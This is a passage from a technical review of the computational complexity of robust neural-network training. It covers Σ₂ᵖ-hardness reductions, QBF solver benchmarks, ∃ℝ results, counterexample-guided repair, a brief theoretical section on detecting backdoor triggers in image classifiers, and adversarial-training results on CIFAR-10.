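The proof also needs a limit on the length of θ, which the theorem doesn't mention. Real parameters meet it easily, because each takes up 16 or 32 bits. Without a limit, the problem could be undecidable. For example, the validity test could accept θ only if its digits record a complete run of a particular program, from start to halt. A valid θ would then exist exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

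### The reduction

To prove hardness, Marro and Lombardi start from a problem that Larry Stockmeyer proved complete in 1976. An instance is a formula R in the same form as in 3SAT, but with its variables divided into two groups, θ and y. The question is whether some assignment to θ makes R impossible to satisfy, whatever the values of y:

∃θ ∀y: not R(θ, y).

The "not" is essential, because asking whether some θ makes R *true* for every y would be no harder than 3SAT. A clause is true for every y only if its θ-literals make it true or it contains a y-variable and its negation. One could drop the second kind of clause, delete the y-literals from the others, and solve an ordinary satisfiability problem. Making R *false* for every y is harder because the clause that fails may have to vary with y.

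The translation into a training problem works as follows:

1. Each variable in θ becomes a parameter of the network. The validity test accepts a setting only if every parameter is 0 or 1.
2. Each variable in y becomes an input coordinate. The ball has its centre at (½, …, ½) and radius ½, and a coordinate above ½ counts as true.
3. The network evaluates R on its parameters and the rounded input. It outputs class 1 if R is true and the input is not the centre, and class 0 otherwise.

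The network assigns class 0 to the centre whatever the parameters are, so it is locally robust there exactly when it assigns class 0 to the whole ball. Every assignment to y appears as a corner of the ball, so this happens exactly when no y satisfies R(θ, y). A valid and robust θ therefore exists if and only if the answer to Stockmeyer's question is yes.

The smallest interesting example has one parameter and one input. Let R be (θ or y) and (θ or not y), with one literal repeated in each clause so that each has three. If θ = 0, the formula requires y to be both true and false, so no y satisfies it and the network is robust. If θ = 1, every y satisfies it. Without the second clause, y = 1 satisfies the formula for either value of θ, so no valid parameter is robust. The table gives the network's output at three inputs.

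| Formula | θ | Input 0.2 (y false) | Centre, 0.5 | Input 0.8 (y true) | Locally robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (θ or y) and (θ or not y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| (θ or y) and (θ or not y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (θ or y) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| (θ or y) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |

The second row shows why the centre needs special treatment. With θ = 1, R is true for both values of y, so a network that only evaluated R would output 1 on the whole ball and count as robust.

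Wurm's network, which counts satisfied clauses, has the same flaw if some of its literals become parameters. In the attack problem, every literal has value 0 at the centre, but a parameter keeps its value there. Adding an input w and the clause (w or w or w) fixes this. That clause has value 0 at the centre, which keeps the score there below the threshold, and an attacker can always satisfy it by setting w to 1. The same addition works for Soltanalian's clauses, with the parameters as biases. Finding robust parameters is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

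### What the validity test does in the proof

The restriction to zeros and ones stops the defender from choosing values that are neither true nor false. Take the formula (θ or y) and (not θ or not y), which is true when θ and y differ. The attacker can always choose y to differ from θ, so no valid parameter is robust. If the network computes the literals of θ the way Wurm's network computes those of an input, then θ and its negation both have value 0 at θ = ½. The two clauses then have the values of y and "not y", which can't both be positive, so the network would be robust even though the correct answer is no.

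The network can also enforce the restriction itself. When parameters have finite precision, Marro and Lombardi's step function can turn each one into 1 if it exceeds ½ and 0 otherwise. Every parameter setting then represents an assignment, and the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-hard even with a validity test that accepts everything. Under that test, "implies" and "and" give equivalent conditions, so the theorem is also true as printed, although the printed reduction doesn't prove it. In both versions, the defender controls only a few designated parameters in an otherwise fixed network, which is not how engineers usually train networks.

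### Other norms, more inputs and a limit on the loss

Marro and Lombardi extend the theorem to every Lᵖ norm and to all classifiers that run in polynomial time, using the same arguments as for attacks.

The theorem covers robustness around a single input, but a useful classifier should be robust around many. Marro shows that this stronger requirement doesn't raise the complexity class. Suppose a quick test identifies the genuine inputs, and the network must be locally robust at all of them. The condition "for every genuine x, and for every x′ in the ball around x" is still a single "for all" over pairs of inputs, so the problem remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

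Finding robust parameters also remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors, must be below a given limit, as long as one can check this in polynomial time. Finding the robust parameters with the lowest loss is at least as hard.

A defender with a fast algorithm for the yes-or-no question could also find the parameters bit by bit, just as an attacker could build an adversarial example. The defender would fix each bit by tightening the validity test.

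### Training is harder than attacking exactly when NP ≠ coNP

Training is harder than attacking if and only if NP ≠ coNP, and both directions can be proved directly from the training problem.

If NP = coNP, every locally robust network has a short proof of its robustness. The parameters θ and that proof together form a certificate for the training problem, so training, like attacking, is in NP.

Conversely, suppose that training is in NP. Certification is the special case of training in which the validity test accepts exactly one parameter setting, so it would also be in NP. Since certification is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP would then be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers shows that every problem in NP would also be in coNP, so NP = coNP.

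### A perfect verifier is not enough

Suppose a defender had a verifier that instantly and correctly decided whether any given network is robust, and returned an adversarial example if it wasn't. The defender would still have to find robust parameters, but could confirm a correct guess with a single call to the verifier.

An obvious approach is to learn from failures:

1. Choose valid parameters that give the correct label to every adversarial example found so far. If there are none, stop and answer no.
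2. Call the verifier. If the network is robust, stop and answer yes.
3. Otherwise, add the new adversarial example to the list and return to step 1.

Choosing the parameters in step 1 is a problem in NP, so the verifier can help solve it after a suitable translation. The loop always reaches the right answer, but it can take exponentially many rounds. For example, let R be true exactly when y = θ, which takes two clauses per parameter, (θᵢ or not yᵢ) and (not θᵢ or yᵢ). Each setting of θ then has one satisfying assignment, y = θ, and this counterexample rules out only that setting. With n parameters, the loop goes through all 2ⁿ settings before it answers no, which is more than a billion rounds for n = 30.

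A smarter method could exploit the fact that the attacker only has to copy θ. But unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no training method can always decide correctly whether robust parameters exist in polynomially many steps, counting each verifier call as one step. The robust training problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so such a method would put every problem in Σ₂ᵖ in Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NP.

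One can reverse the answer of such a method by swapping yes and no at the end. Every question of the form "for all y there is a z" would therefore have an equivalent of the form "there is a y such that for all z". In a longer chain of alternating quantifiers, one could repeatedly swap two neighbouring blocks and merge them with the blocks beside them until only two were left, so all higher levels of the hierarchy would equal the second.

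This conclusion depends on a stronger assumption than the previous one. NP ≠ coNP implies that training and attacking are in different classes, but nobody has proved that it also rules out a fast training method with a perfect verifier. The result also concerns methods that must be right every time, including when no robust parameters exist, which ordinary training algorithms are not designed to prove.

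### Are formulas with "for all" harder in practice?

A complexity class describes the worst case, so Marro and Lombardi use an analogy to suggest that robust training is also hard in practice. *Quantified Boolean formulas* (QBFs) put "there is" and "for all" in front of an ordinary logical formula. They write that QBFs of the form "there is, for all" are much harder to solve in practice than satisfiability problems (SAT), which have only "there is". They conjecture that robust training is likewise harder in practice than attacking, because networks can learn complicated functions with many local optima and because robustness must hold for every input in the ball.

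Solver competitions give some evidence for the first half of this argument. Peyrer and Pulina (2026) report in *The QBF Gallery 2026* that the winner of the main track, CAQE with the preprocessor Bloqqer, solved 154 of 306 formulas (50%) within 900 seconds each. All the qualified solvers together solved 188. Raising the memory limit from 8 to 128 gigabytes made little difference.

SAT solvers did better on their own benchmarks. The winner of the main track in 2025 solved 327 of 400 formulas (82%), although 62 of the 400 had no known answer, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner solved 276, according to *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a research group that took part. The rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* allowed 300 to 600 problems that year, so 276 could be anywhere from 46% to 92% of the total.

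The two percentages aren't directly comparable. SAT solvers had 5,000 seconds per formula, more than five times as long as QBF solvers had. The QBF organisers also removed new formulas that every solver had finished in a trial run. Many of the new formulas they kept switch between "there is" and "for all" far more than once, up to 72 times.

Formulas with a single switch are closer to the training problem, and their difficulty varies widely. In the trial run, with 300 seconds per formula, the solvers together solved all 30 selected formulas about probabilistic reasoning, but only 7 of the 16 that compare configurations of software and other products. The configuration formulas have about a hundred times as many clauses on average, so size could explain the difference. But across the whole track, Peyrer and Pulina found no strong link between difficulty and the number of variables, clauses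 or switches.

One set of artificial formulas closely resembles the problem in Marro and Lombardi's proof. Each formula starts from a list of three-literal clauses whose variables are split into two groups. The question is whether some assignment to the first group ensures that, for every assignment to the second, all three literals in at least one clause have the same value. The table compares the largest number of clauses each solver handled in 900 seconds with its result in the main track. The largest formula had 70 clauses.

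| Solver | Clauses handled | Main-track formulas solved, of 306 |
|---|---|---|
| CAQE with Bloqqer | 13 | 154 |
| DepQBF | 19 | 138 |
| MiniQU | 22 | 114 |
| RAReQS | 11 | 72 |
| Qute | 70 | 72 |
| DynQBF | 70 | 25 |

A 3SAT formula with thirteen clauses has at most 39 variables, and a modern SAT solver would solve it almost instantly. An extra "for all" can therefore make a tiny problem too hard for the best general QBF solver. But the two solvers that solved formulas of every size did poorly in the main track, so the difficulty depends heavily on how well a solver's method suits the formula.

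The loop that learns from failures, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, shows the same dependence. CAQE and RAReQS both use versions of it. On three families of formulas built around equality constraints, neither solver on its own solved formulas beyond size 15, as one would expect if the number of rounds doubles with each step in size. After Bloqqer simplified the formulas, CAQE solved every size up to 70.

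QBF answers are also harder to trust. The SAT Competition requires solvers in its main track to provide a certificate for every answer. In the QBF trial run, 13 solver configurations returned "true" for a formula about the game Connect Four and six returned "false". The organisers settled the disagreement by checking a proof produced by DepQBF, and disqualified the six. One of the disqualified configurations later solved 166 formulas in the main track, 12 more than the official winner.

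The competitions therefore support Marro and Lombardi's claim about formulas, though less clearly than "much harder" suggests. They are weaker evidence about neural networks, because QBF solvers must also prove that no solution exists when there is none, whereas a defender may accept a search that often finds robust parameters and sometimes gives up.

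## What the training result assumes

The proof that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete uses unusual networks, with most weights fixed and the few free parameters restricted to 0 or 1. The perturbation ball contains every input with coordinates between 0 and 1. Most of these features are not what makes the problem hard, but the hardness may come from the fixed weights rather than from robustness.

### Accuracy as the only constraint

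Engineers usually train every weight of a network. If nothing else limits their choice, they can always get a robust but useless constant classifier by setting the last layer's weights to zero and giving one label the highest bias. In the proof by Marro and Lombardi, it is mainly the fixed weights that rule this out. (One could also call every weight free and have the validity test reject any change to the fixed ones. The problem would be the same.)

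Accuracy is a more natural constraint. Marro and Lombardi note that robust training usually requires a minimum accuracy, but their theorem doesn't assume one. If accuracy is the only constraint, every weight is free, and the network must give the correct label to every point within distance μ of each training input. Learning theorists call this *robust memorization*. It requires μ to be less than λ/2, where λ is the smallest distance between two training inputs with different labels, because otherwise the balls of radius μ around those two inputs overlap.

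The closest hardness result is by Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), who proved in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two ReLUs can robustly memorize a given dataset. They describe extending the result to general architectures as very challenging.

Robust training of a network with only two ReLUs can't be Σ₂ᵖ-hard unless NP = coNP. Two ReLUs have only four activation patterns, so a checker can verify robustness on each ball by solving a few linear programs. If some robust setting of the weights can always be written in polynomially many bits, it serves as a certificate for a yes answer, and the problem is in NP. A proof of hardness beyond NP would need networks whose number of ReLUs grows with the dataset.

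If the network is large enough, on the other hand, the answer is always yes. Yu and colleagues show this with an explicit construction for the L∞ norm. Number the labels 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each training input xᵢ with label yᵢ, the network computes

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ − yᵢ/(λ − 2μ) · Σⱼ [ReLU(xᵢⱼ − xⱼ − μ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢⱼ − μ)],

where j runs over the coordinates. If x lies in the ball around xᵢ, every ReLU outputs 0 and Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ. If x lies in the ball around an input with a different label, some coordinate of x differs from that of xᵢ by at least λ − μ. The sum is then at least λ − 2μ, so Eᵢ(x) is at most 0. The network outputs the largest of these values, which is the correct label on every ball.

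For N inputs with n coordinates each, this construction needs 2N + 1 layers and (N − 1)(12n + 5) + 2 nonzero parameters. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the size of the MNIST training set, that is about 565 million parameters in 120,001 layers. Such a network is impractical and might do badly on new images. But an algorithm can construct it in polynomial time, so the decision problem is trivial for architectures that can contain it.

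If the accuracy-only problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, the hard instances must lie between these extremes. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) narrows the range. It measures robustness by the ratio ρ of μ to half the separation, mostly using Euclidean distance. For very small ρ, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization, apart from logarithmic factors. As ρ grows, the network has to be larger. For some datasets, the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² · min(N − 1, n) neurons, which is 196 for a large set of 784-pixel images at ρ = ½. In the L∞ norm, that layer needs 784 neurons once ρ exceeds ½.

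Nobody appears to have proved that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-hard when all the weights are free and accuracy is the only constraint, so the question should count as open. This is the most important gap between the theorem and how engineers train classifiers.

### What a validity test can hide

A badly chosen validity test could make the problem hard for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose the test accepts θ only if θ encodes a satisfying assignment of some large formula. Finding any valid parameters would then be NP-hard, even for a defender who ignored attacks.

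The test of valid parameters in the proof doesn't itself make training hard, since the defender can pass it by setting every parameter to 0. Even a contrived test could not account for the whole theorem. The test must run in polynomial time, so deciding whether any valid θ exists is in NP. The step from NP to Σ₂ᵖ must come from the requirement that the network give the whole ball one label.

In the proof, the hard formula determines the network's fixed weights. This is a fair way to build a worst case, but it again raises the question of whether the theorem would hold if the defender could change those weights too.

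### A ball as large as the input space

If the inputs are images with brightness values between 0 and 1, the ball in the proof contains every possible image. A network that is robust on this ball gives every image the same label, which is a much stronger requirement than robustness to small changes.

Rescaling the input fixes this. For a small radius ε and a centre c, let the network first compute

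zᵢ = ½ + (xᵢ − cᵢ)/(2ε)

for each coordinate and then apply the original network to z. As x moves through the small ball around c, z moves through the whole cube, so the answer to the training problem stays the same. The new step is linear, so it needs no extra neurons. It only multiplies the weights of the first layer by 1/(2ε) and shifts the biases. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of rescaling to show that the size of a robust network depends on the ratio ρ and not on the radius itself.

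In an ordinary image file, the smallest radius is one brightness step, or ε = 1/255. Each pixel can then be one step darker, unchanged or one step brighter, and the formula maps these to 0, ½ and 1. The proof needs no other input values, so robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for perturbations of one brightness step.

Rescaling alone still leaves the robust networks constant, because values of z outside the cube also count as true or false. To change this, one can add a large multiple of

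Σᵢ [ReLU(−zᵢ) + ReLU(zᵢ − 1)]

to the score for class 1. This sum is 0 inside the ball and positive outside it, so every image outside the ball gets class 1 whatever the free parameters are. A robust network now gives one label to the ball and the other to everything else.

A smaller ball requires a steeper network. When ε is one brightness step, the factor 1/(2ε) is 127.5. A validity test that limited every weight to 2 would not exclude these networks, since seven extra layers could each double the signal. A limit on the overall slope would not exclude them either, because dividing all the scores by a large constant makes the network flatter without changing any label. The slope limit would work only if combined with a minimum lead for the winning label. But a lead that is large enough compared with the slope already guarantees robustness, so requiring both would mean assuming much of what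 the defender is trying to achieve.

### Values between true and false

Weights and biases in real networks can take values other than 0 and 1. In the clause-counting network, a parameter of ½ makes a literal and its negation both false. Wurm studies the same effect in the closely related problem of detecting backdoors.

A backdoor *trigger* is a patch of pixel values that makes a network output a chosen label, whatever the rest of the image contains. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data. Detecting a trigger means deciding whether some patch gives every image that carries it the chosen label. This problem has the same form as robust training, with the patch's pixels in place of the parameters. Wurm proved that it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if each pixel of the patch must take its value from a finite list. The proof uses the clause-counting network, allows only the values 0 and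 1 in the patch, and makes "unsatisfied" the chosen label.

If the patch may contain any real numbers, that reduction fails. Wurm's example is the one-clause formula (u or not u or u), which is true for both values of u, so no trigger should exist. The network outputs "unsatisfied" when its count is below ½. But if the patch sets u to ½, the count is 0 and the patch is a trigger. A value of ½ is in effect neither true nor false, and choosing it never hurts the searcher, because lower literal values can only lower the count.

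Wurm suggests that this could explain why many backdoor scanners that use gradients to search over continuous pixel values sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but Wurm leaves open whether it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and notes that a hardness proof would have to defeat the strategy of abstaining.

A penalty seems to be enough to do that. For a patch value u, let

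δ(u) = ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − ½) + ReLU(u − 1).

Between 0 and 1, this is the distance from u to the nearer of the two, and elsewhere it is 0. For each patch pixel, add 2m·δ(u) to the network's count, where m is the number of clauses. The argument has three steps:

1. If every pixel in the patch is 0 or 1, the penalty is 0 and the network behaves as before.
2. Otherwise, round the patch. If the formula is still satisfiable with the rounded values, choose the rest of the image to satisfy it.
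3. Undoing the rounding of u lowers the value of a true literal by 2δ(u). Even if all m clauses depend on that literal, the count falls by at most 2m·δ(u), which the penalty makes up. The total is therefore at least m, and the patch is not a trigger.

In the example, u = ½ now gives a count of 0 plus a penalty of 2 · ½ = 1. This exceeds the threshold of ½, so the patch no longer works. With this change, the reduction is correct for real values, and the real-valued problem is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

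The same argument covers robust training when the free parameters are real-valued biases, since a bias acts like an extra input. It also requires the network to label the centre of the ball correctly. Otherwise the defender could choose a bias of ½, and the penalty would push the whole ball, including the centre, into the other class. The penalty removes the restriction to 0 and 1 for real-valued biases, which the step functions of Marro and Lombardi already do for finite-precision parameters.

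### Unknown weights multiply

Weights are harder to analyse than biases. If the weights are fixed, every value in a ReLU network is a piecewise linear function of the inputs and biases. If the weights are unknown, a signal x that passes through weights w and v in successive layers becomes w·v·x, which multiplies two unknowns. For example, if both layers share the weight w and the network must map an input of 1 to an output of 2, then w² = 2. The only positive solution is √2, which no finite string of digits can represent exactly.

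Questions like this belong to the class **∃ℝ** (read "exists R"), short for the existential theory of the reals. A problem is in ∃ℝ if it reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. ∃ℝ contains NP, since an equation such as x(x − 1) = 0 forces a real variable to be 0 or 1. It lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers expect all three classes to be different.

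Wurm shows that the products alone can cause the difficulty. Suppose a hardware fault can shift each stored weight within a small interval, and we want to know whether some fault and some input together can drive the output into an unsafe region. For networks without ReLUs, whose neurons only multiply and add, the standard verification problems are in P if the weights are known. With uncertain weights, the fault problem is ∃ℝ-complete, even if the intervals shrink as the network grows. In the proof, a signal passes through two uncertain weights a and b and must come out as 1, which gives the equation a·b = 1. Other outputs give equations of the form a + b = c. These two kinds of equation are enough to express every problem in ∃ℝ.

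Robust training adds a "for all" condition to the search for unknown weights. The nearest problem that Wurm classifies is *repair*, which asks whether a network that failed certification can be made to pass by changing at most k weights. If the new weights come from a finite grid, repair is in Σ₂ᵖ. If they can be any real numbers, it is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?" Wurm conjectures that each version is complete for its class. For the grid, this follows from the reduction for robust training if only the designated parameters can change, each can be 0 or 1, and k is the number of those parameters. For real weights, the conjecture is open.

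∃∀ℝ is the second level of a *real hierarchy*, which starts with ∃ℝ and lies entirely inside PSPACE. Schaefer and Štefankovič (2022) point out in *Beyond the Existential Theory of the Reals* that the levels of this hierarchy would be the same as those of the polynomial hierarchy if the formulas allowed addition but not multiplication. Σ₂ᵖ and ∃∀ℝ are therefore equal only if multiplication adds no computational power at the second level.

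Marro and Lombardi's proof that robust training is Σ₂ᵖ-hard still holds for real weights, because a validity constraint can include the equation θ(θ − 1) = 0, which forces θ to be 0 or 1. But there is no longer a proof that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. If the validity constraint consists of polynomial conditions, the best upper bound is ∃∀ℝ.

### Ordinary training is already hard

Training is hard in the worst case even if nobody attacks the network. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer and three outputs, it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether some choice of weights and biases brings the total error on a dataset below a given limit. This holds even if the neurons are linear and the data consist of zeros and ones. The proof encodes equations as data points. For example, if a data point sends a 1 through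 the weights y and z and its target output is 1, fitting it exactly requires y·z = 1.

An earlier proof used a network whose connections were chosen to make training hard, and it included only a sketch of the extension to ReLUs. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022) removed both limitations by proving ∃ℝ-completeness for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Some of their datasets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights. With a single output, the problem is only NP-complete.

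These theorems concern exact solutions, but engineers usually accept a small error. Manurangsi and Reichman (2018) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* that even approximately minimising the squared error of a single ReLU is NP-hard.

The theory of robust training is also less developed than that of ordinary training. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024), Zhang proved in 1992 that ordinary training is ∃ℝ-complete if some of the weights can be fixed in advance. Proofs in 2021 removed that condition, and proofs in 2022 covered fully connected networks. Marro and Lombardi's theorem is comparable to Zhang's. The later proofs don't carry over directly to robust classification, because they use exact output values to determine the weights, while a classification label only requires one score to exceed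 another.

The added difficulty of training for robustness depends on whether each parameter has a limited number of bits, as on a computer, or can be any real number.

| Problem | Parameters of limited length | Real parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a fixed network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Ordinary training | NP-complete | ∃ℝ-complete |
| Robust training with a validity constraint | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and in ∃∀ℝ |

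When parameters have limited bit length, attacking and ordinary training are in the same complexity class, and requiring robustness raises training by one level. With real parameters, ordinary training is already harder than attacking, assuming NP and ∃ℝ differ. In that case, part of the gap between attacker and defender comes from having to choose weights and would exist without a robustness requirement.

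Nobody knows whether ∃ℝ contains Σ₂ᵖ. If it did, one could translate robust training with parameters of limited length into ordinary training with real parameters. Hamm, Meijer and colleagues (2025) give some evidence against containment in *Oracle Separations for ℝPH*, where they prove that if both classes can query the same random oracle, ∃ℝ almost surely doesn't contain Σ₂ᵖ. But such evidence can mislead, since random oracles also separate IP and PSPACE, which are known to be equal.

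For the quadratic classifiers called degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, requiring robustness makes training hard. Without this requirement, linear programming can find a perfect fit in polynomial time if one exists, because each labelled input gives a linear inequality in the polynomial's coefficients. Awasthi and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier of this type is NP-hard.

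Engineers train enormous networks even though training is hard in the worst case. Hamm and colleagues cite this as an example of an ∃ℝ-complete problem that people solve well enough in practice, and credit decades of work on architectures and data. Larger networks also help. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a network with more hidden neurons than data points can always fit the data exactly, unless two identical inputs have different labels. The construction of Yu and colleagues shows that larger networks can help defenders too, but robust memorization can require a width of at least the number of input coordinates, whereas a network only 12 neurons wide can memorize any dataset non-robustly if it is deep enough.

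## How robust training is done, and what it achieves

Engineers train networks that resist attacks, although the exact problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The difficulty comes from the "for all x′" in "there is a θ such that for all x′", which engineers handle in three main ways. *Counterexample-guided training* runs a complete verifier after every attempt. *Adversarial training* covers only the worst inputs that an attack can find. *Certified training* replaces "for all x′" with a bound that is fast to compute.

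### Learning from a verifier's counterexamples

Counterexample-guided training alternates between choosing valid parameters that fit every adversarial example found so far and running the verifier to find a new one.

Take the formula R = (θ or y) and (θ or not y), whose network is robust exactly when no y makes R true. The loop might run as follows:

1. The list is empty, so any valid parameter will do. The loop picks θ = 1.
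2. R is now true for both values of y. The verifier returns the input 0.2, which stands for "y is false".
3. When y is false, R is true exactly when θ is. The loop must therefore pick θ = 0.
4. With θ = 0, R requires y to be both true and false. The verifier proves that the network is robust, and the loop answers yes.

The choice of counterexample can affect how many verifier calls the loop needs. For the formula (θ or y), no parameter is robust. Suppose the loop starts with θ = 1. If the verifier returns an input with y true, both parameter values fail on it and the loop stops after one call. If the verifier returns an input with y false, only θ = 1 fails on it, so the loop tries θ = 0 and needs a second call.

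The loop always ends if the parameters have finite precision, but it may run forever if they are real numbers. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) gives a small example. The model computes θ − x, and its output must be at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1. The loop always picks the θ closest to 0 that meets this requirement on the counterexamples found so far, so it should end at θ = 1. But if the verifier returns the counterexamples 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching ½, the loop sets θ to each of these values and stays below ½ forever. A verifier that returns the worst counterexample, x = 1, would end the loop after one correction. If θ and x can only be multiples of 1/255, the loop must end, but it can need 255 counterexamples instead of one.

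The table lists the results Boetius and colleagues proved about models with real parameters. In every row except the last, the verifier always returns a worst counterexample.

| Model and inputs | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, inputs in a bounded region with flat sides | yes |
| Single ReLU, inputs in a box | yes |
| ReLU network, inputs in a bounded set such as a perturbation ball | unknown |
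| Neural network, unbounded inputs | no |
| Any model, if the verifier may return any counterexample | no |

For a linear model, some corner of the region is always a worst input, and there are only finitely many corners. In a ReLU network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the ball and can move whenever the weights change. The proof that the loop can fail on unbounded inputs doesn't apply either, because it uses counterexamples that grow without bound, which is impossible inside a ball. Neither known case therefore covers local robustness.

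Later work has not closed this gap. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) still notes that the loop gives a safe result if it terminates, but that termination is not guaranteed in general. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) proves termination for a more elaborate loop that repairs controllers. The proof shows that each kind of step can happen only finitely many times, but one of its assumptions is that the repair step always finds a repair that satisfies the current constraints if one exists. For ReLU networks, finding such a repair can itself be NP-hard.

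In experiments, the repair loop usually ends. Boetius and colleagues repaired networks for handwritten digits, aircraft collision avoidance, particle collisions and database indexing. On the two larger kinds of network, repair usually took fewer rounds when the verifier searched for the worst counterexample, but it usually finished sooner when the verifier stopped at the first one, because each call took less time. Repair of the digit network was faster still when PGD ran first and the verifier was called only if PGD found nothing. PGD found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier.

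Engineers also use the loop to build controllers with safety proofs. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses it to train a controller together with a second network whose values prove that the controller is safe. When the verifier Marabou finds a counterexample, the loop adds several nearby points to the training data, so that the networks learn to behave well in the whole neighbourhood rather than just memorise one point.

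Wurm points out that repair tools often search over continuous weights and then round them. Rounding changes the network, so the verifier has to check it again. A larger practical problem is that every iteration of the loop needs a complete verification, and nothing in the loop makes the network easier to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on verifying controllers, describes getting a verifier-friendly network from counterexamples alone as a challenge.

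### Adversarial training

Adversarial training keeps the counterexamples and drops the verifier. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed it in 2014 with a one-step attack. In 2018 Madry and colleagues gave it the form that most engineers still use, a nested optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of max over x′ ∈ B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y).

Here L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy for the correct label y. The outer minimum corresponds to "there is a θ" and the inner maximum to "for all x′". Marro and Lombardi say that this link between quantifiers and nested optimisation is the intuition behind several of their theorems. If the largest cross-entropy on a ball is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the correct label has a probability above ½ everywhere in the ball, so the network is both locally robust and correct there.

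In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. With the usual ten steps of PGD, training takes about nine times as much compute, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024).

The loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the inner maximum, so training can reduce that loss without reducing the maximum. For example, training can make the network's adversarial examples harder for PGD to find.

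This happens most severely with the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one step of size ε and so tests only one corner of the ball. A network can pass this test even if the wrong label's score rises on the way to the corner, as long as it falls again before reaching it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at ε = 12/255 that classified 80.23% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Adding random noise before the step raised robust accuracy to 30.17% but lowered clean accuracy to 62.56%.

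Using more attack steps in training improves robustness. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training with "free" adversarial training, which saves time by reusing gradients. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD training reached 46.95% robust accuracy and free training 40.23%. At 16/255, PGD training reached 22.29% and free training zero. But no fixed number of steps is guaranteed to find the maximum loss, so adversarial training gives no proof of robustness however long it runs.

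### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and records a lower robust accuracy when a better attack reduces it. The table shows some of its results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, as of April 2026.

| Training | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD, by Madry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
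| With 100 million synthetic images | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| With 50 million synthetic images from better image generators | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| With 300 million synthetic images, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

A variant of the top network adds an operation after training. Its robust accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but fell to 73.10% under an attack that worked around the new operation, slightly below the original network's accuracy.

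*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher robust accuracy of 74.97%, with 95.76% clean accuracy, though this result is not on the leaderboard. They trained a vision transformer, an architecture that compares all parts of an image with each other, on a mixture of real and synthetic images. Much of the result came from training for 10,000 passes over the data, since a network of the same size had reached 72.17% robust accuracy after 2,000.

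Neither of these leading networks is a ReLU network. The one by Bartoldson and colleagues uses SiLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and the other is a transformer, which multiplies computed values together. Marro and Lombardi's results for all polynomial-time classifiers at finite precision still cover both networks, but verifiers built around ReLUs can't split them into linear cases.

To find out how far scale could take adversarial training, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

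L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. In their full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. The fit showed that the previous record holder was too large for its training data. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59%, about one point more.

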